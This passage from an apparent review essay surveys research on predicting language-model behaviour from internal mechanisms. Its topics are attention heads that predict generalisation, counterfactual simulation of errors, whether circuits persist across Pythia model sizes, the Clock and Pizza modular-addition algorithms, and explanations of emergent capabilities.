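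| Number of layers and heads, and penalty on large weights | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other models shared a model's number of layers and weight penalty, those settings were the best single predictor of its rule. When no other model had the same combination, the settings had almost no predictive value, and signals from inside the model did better. The tracking head added information even when the settings were familiar, because among models with the same settings that behaved differently on the new strings, those with a tracking head tended to follow the nesting rule more. Five general statistics, such as the largest attention weight, predicted as well as the tracking head without using the idea of nesting, but they require a set of models whose behaviour on new strings is already known, while the head can be read without one. However, Li and colleagues had identified the tracking heads in this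 same population, so predicting held-out models is a weaker test of the tracking-head idea than it looks.

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 language models trained to turn English statements into questions. A model should turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but the training examples also fit the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb to the front. The researchers looked for an attention head that attends to the main auxiliary, and found one in 59 models. Of those 59, 76 per cent mostly followed the correct rule on new sentences, and 85 per cent of all the models that did so had the head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models, or 67 per cent, mostly followed the correct rule, so finding the head raised the chance that a model would do so only modestly, from 67 to 76 per cent.

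### A head that worked against the rule it predicted

To test whether the bracket models used their tracking heads, Li and colleagues ablated every head by making it spread its attention evenly over the string. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 per cent on average. The effect on new strings was often large, and it depended on the kind of head. Some heads always favoured the positions that broke the nesting rule. Models with these heads followed the rule less after the ablation, as expected. Other heads switched between positions that broke the rule and positions that didn't, depending on whether the string ended on a violation. Models with these switching heads followed the rule more after the ablation, so the heads had been suppressing the rule even though their presence was a sign of it.

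This finding is slightly less striking than it sounds, because it depends on sorting the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. A forecaster would have only their behaviour on familiar strings, where both kinds tended to support the nesting rule. A quarter of the switching heads changed to favouring violations on the new strings. In the question models, ablating the predictive heads changed performance on new sentences by less than a percentage point. Li and colleagues describe the reversal in the bracket models as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

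Across the bracket models, the ablation's effect on familiar strings correlated at only 0.24 with its effect on new ones. Researchers who disable a head and see no drop in performance on familiar strings therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't need it. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits may compensate on familiar strings but fail on unusual ones.

### Predicting which answers are wrong

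Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with eight billion weights. They tried to predict whether its answers would be correct on five tasks:

- picking out the name that a sentence does not repeat
- judging whether a price falls within a range
- naming the country of a city
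- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- obeying an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter

They then changed details that should not matter, for example by adding typos or using Chinese names.

For each task they started from an account of the intermediate values that the model computes, and located those values inside it. In the city task, one such value is the country. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, takes the value that the model computed for a new prompt and inserts it into runs on familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly. In its simplest form, the score is

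score(x) = (number of altered runs that give the expected answer) / (number of altered runs)

where the expected answer is what the account says the inserted value should produce. If the model answers "Japan" to a new prompt and the inserted value also makes the familiar runs answer "Japan", the model probably reached its answer by the usual route. Their other method, value probing, trains a classifier to read the intermediate value directly and treats an unclear reading as a warning of error.

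Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with classifiers trained on its internal activity without regard to what that activity causes. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten altered settings and improved the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. With Chinese names it scored 0.997, against 0.767 for the model's confidence. Value probing was much less consistent and scored only 0.611 on the same test.

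Simulation's advantage over confidence grew as the prompts became more unusual. In one version of the city task, the prompt gives two worked examples from a single country and then asks about a city in another country. With examples from Vietnam, the model got 89 per cent right, and confidence and simulation predicted its errors about equally well, scoring 0.933 and 0.932. With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72 per cent and confidence's score fell to 0.739, while simulation's stayed at 0.931.

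Knowing the mechanism helped less when the account of it was vague. For the exam questions, Huang and colleagues knew only how the model handles the multiple-choice format, not how it does algebra or law. On unaltered questions, the model's confidence was a better predictor (0.810) than the mechanism (0.785). Simulation also requires the new prompt and usually the model's answer to it, so it is closer to checking an answer than to forecasting one.

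### Must a predictive signal be a cause?

Huang and colleagues hold that only features the model uses to reach its answer can reliably indicate how it will behave. They found many places in the model from which they could predict correctness on familiar prompts. Very few still worked on unfamiliar prompts, and those few were the places that affected the answer. Geiger and colleagues give a philosophical reason to expect this. They adopt a view of explanation in which identifying a cause must tell us what would have happened if things had been different, and a forecaster facing a new input asks much the same question.

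Li and colleagues reply that other sciences learn much from correlations. Geneticists can link red hair to painkiller tolerance without assuming that the hair causes it. Interventions can also mislead. Editing a gene can activate p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, so biologists may unintentionally select cells with defective p53 and then draw the wrong conclusion about the gene. Disabling part of a neural network might similarly affect more than that part.

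The two results conflict less than they seem to because they concern different predictions. Li and colleagues compared models, and a head can identify the models that follow the nesting rule even if it doesn't help them follow it, as long as the training that produces the rule also tends to produce that head. Huang and colleagues compared inputs to one model, which has the same heads whatever the prompt, so predicting which of its answers are wrong requires something that varies with the input.

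Even values that affect a model's answer may not predict its errors well. Huang and colleagues found that some values in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

A predictive signal need not be a cause, but relying on one that isn't is risky. A barometer usually falls before a storm without causing it, but it also falls when someone carries it up a mountain. Similarly, a head that merely accompanies a rule is useful only as long as training keeps producing the two together. The head's score in the bracket models fell from 0.85 to 0.73 under new settings, although Li and colleagues had no purely causal signal to compare it with. Huang and colleagues' results favour looking for causes when inputs differ a lot from those already studied.

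### The model has to exist first

Researchers have only begun to try this on much harder problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition in which entrants examine a model that has solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem and predict whether it would still succeed on altered versions, such as one with different side lengths for a triangle. In early trials on a model with eight billion weights, a classifier that used the model's internal activity was right 58 per cent of the time (margin of error about 8 points), and one that used the model's confidence was right 69 per cent of the time (about 10 points). Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Neither method used an account of how the model solves the problems.

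All these studies also examine models that are already trained. A forecaster needs the finished weights to use the tracking head, and counterfactual simulation also requires finding the right values inside the model and running it on the new prompt. Li and colleagues' third method used roughly what is known before training, such as the number of layers and the penalty on large weights. It did best when other models shared the same settings, but was close to chance when none did. A model larger than any before it will have settings that no earlier model shared.

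Even models trained with identical settings did not always learn the same rule. When Li and colleagues varied only the starting weights or the order of the data, the share of test strings that a model rejected often changed by ten percentage points or more, and in the most extreme case by over ninety. None of the 90 one-layer models learned the nesting rule, so they were more predictable in that respect.

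## Are mechanisms found in small models still there in larger ones?

The simplest way to predict a larger model's abilities from a small one is to assume that the larger model will contain the same mechanisms. To test this, researchers need models that differ in little besides size. They often use Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. The research group EleutherAI trained them on the same text, about 300 billion tokens, and published checkpoints from every run.

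### What counts as the same mechanism?

These models all have different weights, so researchers first have to decide what would count as finding the same mechanism in two of them. Trott (2025) proposes five ways that mechanisms can correspond across models in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. The table applies them to the previous-token head, which gives the induction head its shifted keys.

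| Correspondence | What it means for a previous-token head in a second model |
|---|---|
| Functional | Some head does the same job |
| Developmental | The head forms after a similar amount of training |
| Positional | The head is in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | An induction head in a later layer uses its output |
| Configurational | Its weights lie in a similar region of the space of possible weights |

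Trott thinks only the functional kind is strictly necessary. A head's exact position can't carry over between models, because the heads in a layer work in parallel and their order is arbitrary, so head 6 of layer 4 in one model has no special relation to the head with the same number in another.

Trott tested when and where previous-token heads form in 36 Pythia models, with nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. At each of 16 checkpoints, Trott ran every model on ten English stories and measured how much of each head's attention went to the preceding token. At every size, strong previous-token heads tended to appear after about 2 billion tokens of training. Their position was much less consistent. In the smallest models, the head formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. The larger models formed them slightly earlier, and their strongest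 heads put more of their attention on the preceding token.

Trott did not test what these heads contribute to the models' predictions, so two heads that look alike may affect those predictions differently. Even if their effects are the same, a forecaster can say only that some head in the larger model will attend to the previous token, not which one, so anyone who wanted to disable it would have to search for it again.

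### One algorithm, changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested whether whole circuits persist. They used four short tasks:

- completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary"
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32
- following "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and not "is"
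- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence

They looked for a circuit for each task at all 154 checkpoints, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Disabling the connections one at a time would have taken too long, so they estimated how much each one mattered from gradients, which training also uses to adjust the weights. The estimate compares the normal prompt with an altered one, such as a version in which Mary gives the drink. They then took the smallest set of top-scoring connections that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

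They worked out the algorithm for only the first task. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pass this on to name-mover heads, which therefore attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Copy-suppression heads make "John" less likely.

To test whether this algorithm persisted, Tigges and colleagues disabled the heads responsible for each step and compared the damage with that from disabling everything that could affect the same step. Disabling those heads generally caused more than half of the damage, and more than 70 per cent for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads. These shares stayed steady from when the circuit formed until the end of training, and they were high in all five model sizes from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights.

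The individual heads did change. In the model with 160 million weights, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the same model's main successor head, which finds a number or a weekday and makes the model more likely to output the next one, lost this behaviour just as it was growing stronger in a head in a later layer. The model did the tasks about as well as before.

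The circuits also differed between sizes. The one in the 160-million-weight model had no heads that detect duplicates directly, while those in the larger models did. Larger models' circuits tended to have more components, with a correlation between model size and number of components of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. But Pythia has only six sizes in this range, so the weaker correlations could easily be due to chance.

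This is good evidence that a simple algorithm can persist across a seventeen-fold increase in model size, but it covers only one algorithm in one family of models. Because the score is just above 50 per cent, the models may also reach the answer in ways that the account does not include.

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and every model except the smallest finished training with about the same performance. A forecaster could therefore have predicted from the scores alone that the next larger model would do these tasks about as well. A forecaster who knew the circuit could also predict how that model works internally, for example that disabling the heads that copy names would make it less likely to output "Mary".

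### Features that change with size

Later studies found larger changes when they compared features instead of circuits. A feature is a pattern of activity inside a model that represents a concept, such as smallness or chemistry. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) looked for features in the largest Pythia model using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a few features at a time. They ran the model on exam questions, had another language model label the features, and kept those with reliable labels. Then they checked which of the labelled concepts were active in smaller Pythia models. Fewer than 5 per cent were active in models with under 200 million weights, compared with about 95 per cent in the model with 410 million.

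This jump occurs between 160 million and 410 million weights. Tigges and colleagues found the same name-copying algorithm on both sides of it, which is compatible with the jump because a model can copy a name without representing chemistry. But the jump may be less sudden than it appears. The autoencoder had learned only the largest model's features, so Sawmya and colleagues had to rotate each smaller model's activity to line it up with the largest model's. A small model that represents chemistry differently could therefore appear not to represent it at all. A forecaster with only the smaller models also could not have used this method, because its list of concepts comes from the largest model.

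Anthropic compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model handle several languages. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, Haiku uses the same core features for smallness and oppositeness. These activate a feature for largeness, which the model then turns into a word in the language of the question. The researchers also gave both models paragraphs with their translations, and measured what share of the features active in either version were active in both. This share was higher in Haiku than in the smaller model, especially between Chinese and English or French.

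Such a change could affect what a model can do. If a model has separate features for each language, what it learns from English text may be of little use in Chinese. A forecaster who assumed that a larger model would keep the smaller one's separate features might therefore underestimate the larger model in languages with little training text. But two models are not enough to establish a trend, and they may differ in more than size. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes models retrained on different mixtures of languages, which formed shared representations even when no language dominated. This rules out the simple explanation that models share representations only because one language dominates their training text. The paper does not compare models of different sizes, so it leaves open why a larger model would share more.

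### Two ways to add on a clock face

A larger network may also do the same task with a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 59, a task much like the one on which Nanda and colleagues had explained grokking. Some networks used the Clock algorithm, the addition by rotation that Nanda's team had found. Others used the Pizza algorithm, which also places the two numbers on a circle but then takes the midpoint between their positions instead of adding their angles.

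A clock face shows why this works. If two hours add up to 12, the point halfway between them lies on the line from 12 to 6. Every other sum has its own line through the centre, so a network can usually work out the sum from the line the halfway point is on.

| Hours | Sum on a clock | Halfway point |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 1 | 12 | towards 12, 87% of the way from the centre to the rim |
| 10 and 2 | 12 | towards 12, 50% of the way |
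| 8 and 4 | 12 | towards 6, 50% of the way |
| 9 and 3 | 12 | at the centre |
| 7 and 1 | 8 | at the centre |

The method fails for opposite hours because the point halfway between them is always the centre, so 9 + 3 and 7 + 1 give the same point. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause the same trouble. Networks reduce the problem by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues left one Pizza network with a single circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent.

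A network's attention largely determined which algorithm it learned. Zhong and colleagues varied the attention from uniform, where every position gets the same weight, to ordinary learned attention. Networks closer to uniform attention learned the Pizza, and those closer to ordinary attention learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, which have longer vectors, the boundary moved towards ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network makes its other layers more powerful but helps attention less, since each attention weight is still a single number.

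At some intermediate settings, then, a narrow network would tend to learn the Clock and a wide one the Pizza, and both could get every sum right. Someone who had studied the narrow network would correctly predict the wide one's score. But they would be wrong if they also predicted that removing all but one of its circles would affect all pairs of numbers equally, because a Pizza network does worst on pairs that are nearly opposite each other on the remaining circle.

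Adding layers also reduced how often the networks arranged their numbers in clean circles. About a third of the one-layer networks did so, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues did not work out in detail what the remaining networks did.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one more abstract procedure rather than separate algorithms. They compare this procedure to the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 satisfies both. Similarly, they argue, each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers that lie close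 together on one circle, and the network combines the groups.

Their theory predicts that the number of different circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of circuits and concluded that networks with uniform attention and networks with learned attention use the same algorithm and have representations of the same shape.

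Whether a mechanism persists therefore depends partly on how abstractly researchers describe it. A more abstract description holds for more networks but usually supports fewer forecasts about any one of them. Researchers can use McCracken and colleagues' account to estimate how many circles a network will use for a new modulus. But they can't tell from the general procedure alone whether the network will be less sure of its answer when two numbers are nearly opposite on a circle, which is how Zhong and colleagues told their networks apart.

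### An ability that the smaller models lacked

All these comparisons use tasks that the smaller network can already do. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a task that the smaller models can't do. They gave three sizes of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing would score 25 per cent. They tested whether each model chose the right letter and whether it favoured the text of the right answer.

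| Weights | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The middle model could apparently identify some of the answers but could not connect them to their letters. To check this, Lieberum and colleagues used artificial questions that could be answered without any knowledge, by choosing the option that matched a given random token. Only the largest model did better than chance.

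In that model, 32 attention heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80 per cent of the direct effect in favour of the correct letter. The heads that Lieberum and colleagues examined most closely attended from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copied it. These heads seemed to find the letter partly by its position in the list, such as second or third. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this only partly explained what the heads did.

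Nobody could have found this circuit in the model with 7 billion weights, because that model could not do the task. The gap between its two scores still suggested to a forecaster that it lacked the step from answer to letter, and that a model that gained this step could use more of its knowledge. The forecaster could probably also have found heads that attend to an earlier token and copy it, since much smaller models have them. But the presence of these heads does not show whether, or at what size, training will combine them into a circuit for multiple choice.

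Size may not be the main reason that only the largest model could answer multiple-choice questions. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller models failed because such questions are rare in the training text, not because the task is hard for a network to learn. If so, a smaller model trained on more of these questions might have formed the circuit too.

### What persistence allows a forecaster to infer

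Suppose a researcher uses a small model's circuit for a task to forecast what a larger model from the same family will do. The researcher has to assume that the larger model will form the same circuit and that the circuit will work at least as well there. Both assumptions held for the name-copying task in Pythia. If the larger model doesn't form the circuit, the forecast about its behaviour may still come true, as it would for the wide Pizza networks. It is therefore safer to forecast that a larger model will still be able to do a task than that it will do it in the same way.

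The two forecasts differ on unusual inputs. If a small model adds with a lookup table and a larger one learns to repeat one procedure for every column, a researcher who expects the table to persist will correctly predict the larger model's accuracy on three-digit sums but greatly underestimate it on ten-digit ones.

Researchers can compare a circuit across model sizes only on a task that the small model can already do. If the small model lacks a capability, they have no circuit to look for in the larger ones. Evidence from other tasks does not help much. Even a long record of circuits that persisted would leave out every ability that only the larger models have, so it would be the same however many new abilities those models had gained.

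Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it may widen as models grow. The new abilities that appear in larger models are one reason to expect this. If someone had traced the John-and-Mary circuit through all three sizes of Chinchilla and found it unchanged, they could rightly have expected the largest model to complete that sentence, but they would have had no more reason than before to expect it to answer multiple-choice questions.

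## Can mechanisms explain why some capabilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Chinchilla's scores on multiple-choice questions stayed near chance from 1 billion to 7 billion weights, then reached 68 per cent at 70 billion. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted near-chance scores at 70 billion too. Researchers call a capability emergent when it appears over a narrow range of model size or training time, after near-chance performance. Wei, Tay and colleagues made the idea well known in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They define an ability to do a task from a few worked examples as emergent if models score at chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it, a definition that *Agentic Large Language Models* restates.

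Researchers disagree about whether a sudden jump in capability comes from how they score the model's answers, a change inside the model, or chance in a single training run. Each explanation gives forecasters a different basis for prediction.

### A jump that comes from the scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that emergence often results from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, gets 0.80^10, or 11 per cent, of the answers right. At 95 per cent per token, it gets 60 per cent of them right.

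A smooth fall in loss can therefore look like a sudden jump in capability. In the made-up example below, the loss on each token of a ten-token answer halves each time the model grows tenfold. The probability of getting one token right is e^(−loss), and the probability of getting the whole answer right is that number to the tenth power.

| Weights | Loss per token (nats) | Right token | Whole answer right |
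|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.69 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 0.35 | 71% | 3% |
| 1 billion | 0.17 | 84% | 18% |
| 10 billion | 0.087 | 92% | 42% |
| 100 billion | 0.043 | 96% | 65% |

On a test with 100 questions, the smallest model would usually get nothing right, so the test would not show its steady progress. Schaeffer's team found this pattern in real addition problems. When they used new metrics, larger models predicted more and more of the digits correctly, with no sudden jump (Quanta Magazine, 2024).

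A forecaster who had measured the loss per token in the three smallest models above could have assumed it would keep halving and predicted 42 and 65 per cent for the other two before anyone trained them, without knowing anything about how the models add. The jump still matters to users, because a single wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong.

### Jumps that a smoother score does not remove

Some jumps remain when the metric changes. According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), Schaeffer's team itself found that 8 per cent of the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, remained. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and some kinds of translation as tasks that still show jumps. It also questions the criterion Schaeffer's team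 used, which counted a test as emergent only if the gap between the best and worst scores was 100 times the median difference.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested checkpoints of language models on two sets of exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. It measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. All three began to improve only after the loss on the training text fell below a certain value.

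Scaling laws predict loss well, so if a capability appears below a known loss threshold, a developer could work out when a planned model will cross it. But researchers can measure the threshold only from models that have already crossed it, so they don't know the threshold for a capability that no model has yet shown.

### A smooth curve made of many small jumps

If capabilities do arrive suddenly, it is odd that the average loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation. They suppose that what a model knows consists of separate skills, or quanta, and that it has either learned a given skill or not. Training teaches the most used skills first, and a larger model gets further down the list. The frequency of use follows a power law, so that skill number *k* helps to predict a randomly chosen token with probability

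p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a constant and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over every *k*, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that each token depends on only one skill, and that the average loss on it is *b* before the model learns the skill and *a* afterwards. A model that has learned the first *n* skills then has an average loss of

L_n = a · (p_1 + … + p_n) + b · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) = a + (b − a) · Σ_(k>n) p_k

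The remaining sum covers the skills that the model still lacks. For large *n* it is close to an integral, and since the integral of k^−(α+1) from *n* to infinity is n^−α / α,

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) · n^−α / (α · ζ(α+1))

The loss therefore falls as a power of the number of skills, *n*. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, *n* is proportional to the size of the model, and the formula has the same shape as an ordinary scaling law.

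The table gives the share of the removable loss, meaning the part above *a*, that is left after a model has learned a given number of skills. An α of 1 makes the arithmetic easy to check, while 0.083 is the value that Michaud and colleagues measured for the six smaller of seven Pythia models. (The seventh did not fit the trend.)

| Skills learned | Removable loss left, α = 1 | Removable loss left, α = 0.083 |
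|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 39% | 92% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 54% |

With the Pythia value, the hundredth skill alone removes only about 0.05 per cent of the removable loss, which is too little to notice on the average curve. But on the few tokens that need the skill, the loss drops from *b* to *a* all at once.

### How well the model fits

Michaud and colleagues first built a task that met their assumptions. It had 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether an odd number of three particular bits were 1. Larger networks learned more of the subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, and each network had either learned a given subtask or not. The average loss still fell smoothly as the networks grew. This shows the explanation can work, but only for data designed to suit it.

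The pattern was less clear in real text, where the Pythia models improved on most tokens at several sizes rather than one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens draw on several skills, but improvement would also be gradual if there were no separate skills at all. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

They also tried to count the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients, assuming that such tokens rely on the same part of the network. One group consisted of tokens that continue a numerical sequence. If α is 0.083, group size should fall with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is consistent with the theory, but it would also fit any α from 0.04 to 0.44, which means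 that a model with ten times as many weights might remove anywhere from 9 to 64 per cent of the removable loss.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) provides better evidence that a smooth loss can hide jumps. The researchers trained a transformer with nine million weights to add three-digit numbers. They tracked the loss on each token of the answers and split every change in loss into parts by the direction in which the weights had moved. Then they grouped tokens whose curves looked alike.

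Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves recovered the position of the digit but not the skill of carrying. In the best group, only 51 per cent of the tokens involved a carry. Grouping tokens by movement along single directions produced one group in which 97 per cent did. About a third of the groups found this way had a jump after the average loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did. A model with 40 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, gave similar groups for points of grammar, such as when to expect "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

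I trust the groups more than the suddenness of the jumps. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a jump to the point where a curve bends most sharply, but even a gradual curve has such a point. Their method also needs checkpoints from the whole training run, so it can only identify jumps that have already happened.

### Where does a particular skill come in the order?

The quantization model predicts the average loss without identifying any of the skills. If the hundredth skill were long addition and the thousandth were rhyming, swapping them would not change the loss curve. To forecast a named capability, someone has to find its place in the order by other means.

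Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often the skill would help predict the training text. Suppose a model needs 1,000 useful examples to learn a skill. If the skill helps with one token in a million, the model needs a billion tokens of training text. If it helps with one in ten billion, the model needs ten trillion. A developer who knew the frequency could compare the number of tokens needed with the planned size of the dataset to predict whether the next model will have the skill.

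For some capabilities, counting seems feasible. To count multiple-choice questions, for example, one can search the training text for lists of options labelled A to D. Passages that reward planning or deception are much harder to count. With Pythia's value of α, a tenfold error in the estimated frequency makes the forecast wrong by a factor of ten for the required amount of text and about eight for the required model size.

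A capability may also need several skills at once, and so appear only when the model has learned the rarest one. Michaud and colleagues admit that they treat skills as independent, although some probably build on others.

### The same size, different results

Large training runs are expensive, so most studies of emergence have only one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues instead trained 200 small transformers at each size, differing only in their random seeds. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, written in reverse order with hints to mark each position, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

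At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, as some models handled the longer numbers well and others failed. As the models grew, the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. But the share of models that got more than 20 per cent of the sums right mostly rose gradually, because greater size was raising the probability that a run would succeed.

A gradual rise in the chance of success can look like emergence. Suppose the chance is 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent at four increasing model sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 71 per cent chance of seeing a clean switch from failure to success.

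| What a single run per size shows | Probability |
|---|---|
| Success from the second size onwards | 15% |
| Success from the third size onwards | 34% |
| Success only at the largest size | 23% |
| Success at some size, then failure at a larger one | 25% |
| Success at every size, or at none | 4% |

Three researchers could therefore report three different thresholds, although the underlying odds changed steadily and were the same for all of them.

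Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold, but at a smaller model size than a single run would suggest. Models with one layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. Successful runs appeared quite suddenly, starting at three layers when the researchers varied depth and at two heads per layer when they varied width, though most runs at those sizes still failed.

Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, the highest loss on any token of the answer. The models still formed two clusters, so the clusters did not come from the all-or-nothing scoring.

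Training hundreds of full-sized language models was too expensive, so the researchers imitated separate runs. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 10 per cent MMLU questions, the smaller model's runs split into two groups. One scored near zero and did not answer in the required format, and the other scored 25 per cent (chance) or above. The larger model scored around chance or better in every run. The losses on ordinary training text, however, formed a single cluster.

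These restarts are weaker evidence than the addition models because the restarts shared most of their weights at the start. Much of the difference between the two groups was also only in their ability to answer with a letter.

Larger models are not always more likely to give the right answer. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to turn statements into questions, a task on which several earlier studies had found that scores cluster across random seeds. They tested the models on sentences where the correct rule gives a different answer from the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb. Models with three layers scored around 70 per cent. Most models with six layers scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they consistently followed the wrong rule. A forecast based only on the six-layer models' average score would therefore have been wrong for almost all of them.

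### What changes inside the model

Zhao and colleagues showed that seeds matter without identifying what the successful runs had learned. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for it in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using ten seeds at each of five sizes. They chose four tasks:

- finishing a string of tokens that has already appeared once
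- completing a word from earlier in the text, such as "atten" with "tion"
- continuing a numbered list
- completing the sentence about John and Mary with "Mary"

They used a single prompt for each task and counted a model as capable once the right token became its most likely next token. Then they searched for the first checkpoint where this happened.

In the string task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million weights. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average, although the timing varied a lot between seeds. The probability of the right token stayed very small and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Because this probability is a continuous measure of a single token, the metric objection does not explain the jump.

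To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the checkpoint just after the jump with the one just before. They ran the earlier model but made one attention head attend where the same head attends in the later model, leaving everything else unchanged, including what the head copies. After testing each head this way, they replaced the attention patterns of the 16 heads that had helped most. This recovered most of the later model's performance. In the string task, these heads included a previous-token head and a copying head, the pair that makes induction work.

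The earlier checkpoint could therefore already do nearly everything the task requires, and mainly lacked the ability to attend to the right positions. This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, but it is weakened because the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery. For different strings in the largest models, the sets of important heads overlapped by only 23 per cent on average, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. The jump also came at different times for different prompts, so a test with many prompts would show a more gradual rise.

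Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks with known answers to study why the right pattern is hard to find. In one task, a transformer was given a row of 16 random bits and had to predict a second row, in which each bit depended on three particular bits of the first. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped each time the model found the right bits for another position. When the researchers nudged every attention head towards the correct bits, the model learned the task almost immediately.

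The task was harder when rows were longer or patterns used about half of the bits, which may be because there were more combinations of bits to choose from. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8 out of 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. With 32 bits, the models had learned almost nothing after 10,000 steps unless each output depended on only one bit or on all of them.

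Adding attention heads helped, and Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head has an independent chance of learning the pattern. If that chance were 5 per cent over the course of training, a model with 8 heads would succeed 34 per cent of the time, and one with 32 heads 81 per cent. Steadily increasing model size would then gradually raise the probability of success, as Zhao and colleagues observed. This calculation is too simple for the real tasks, which require several heads to learn matching patterns.

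Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that their language models were small and their tasks elementary. Nobody has shown that learning where to attend is also what delays a capability such as writing a long proof, which may depend much more on knowledge or on what the MLPs compute.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Many of the capabilities people want to forecast are measured by multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how scores on these tests become less closely related to scale, using five model families and twelve well-known benchmarks, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

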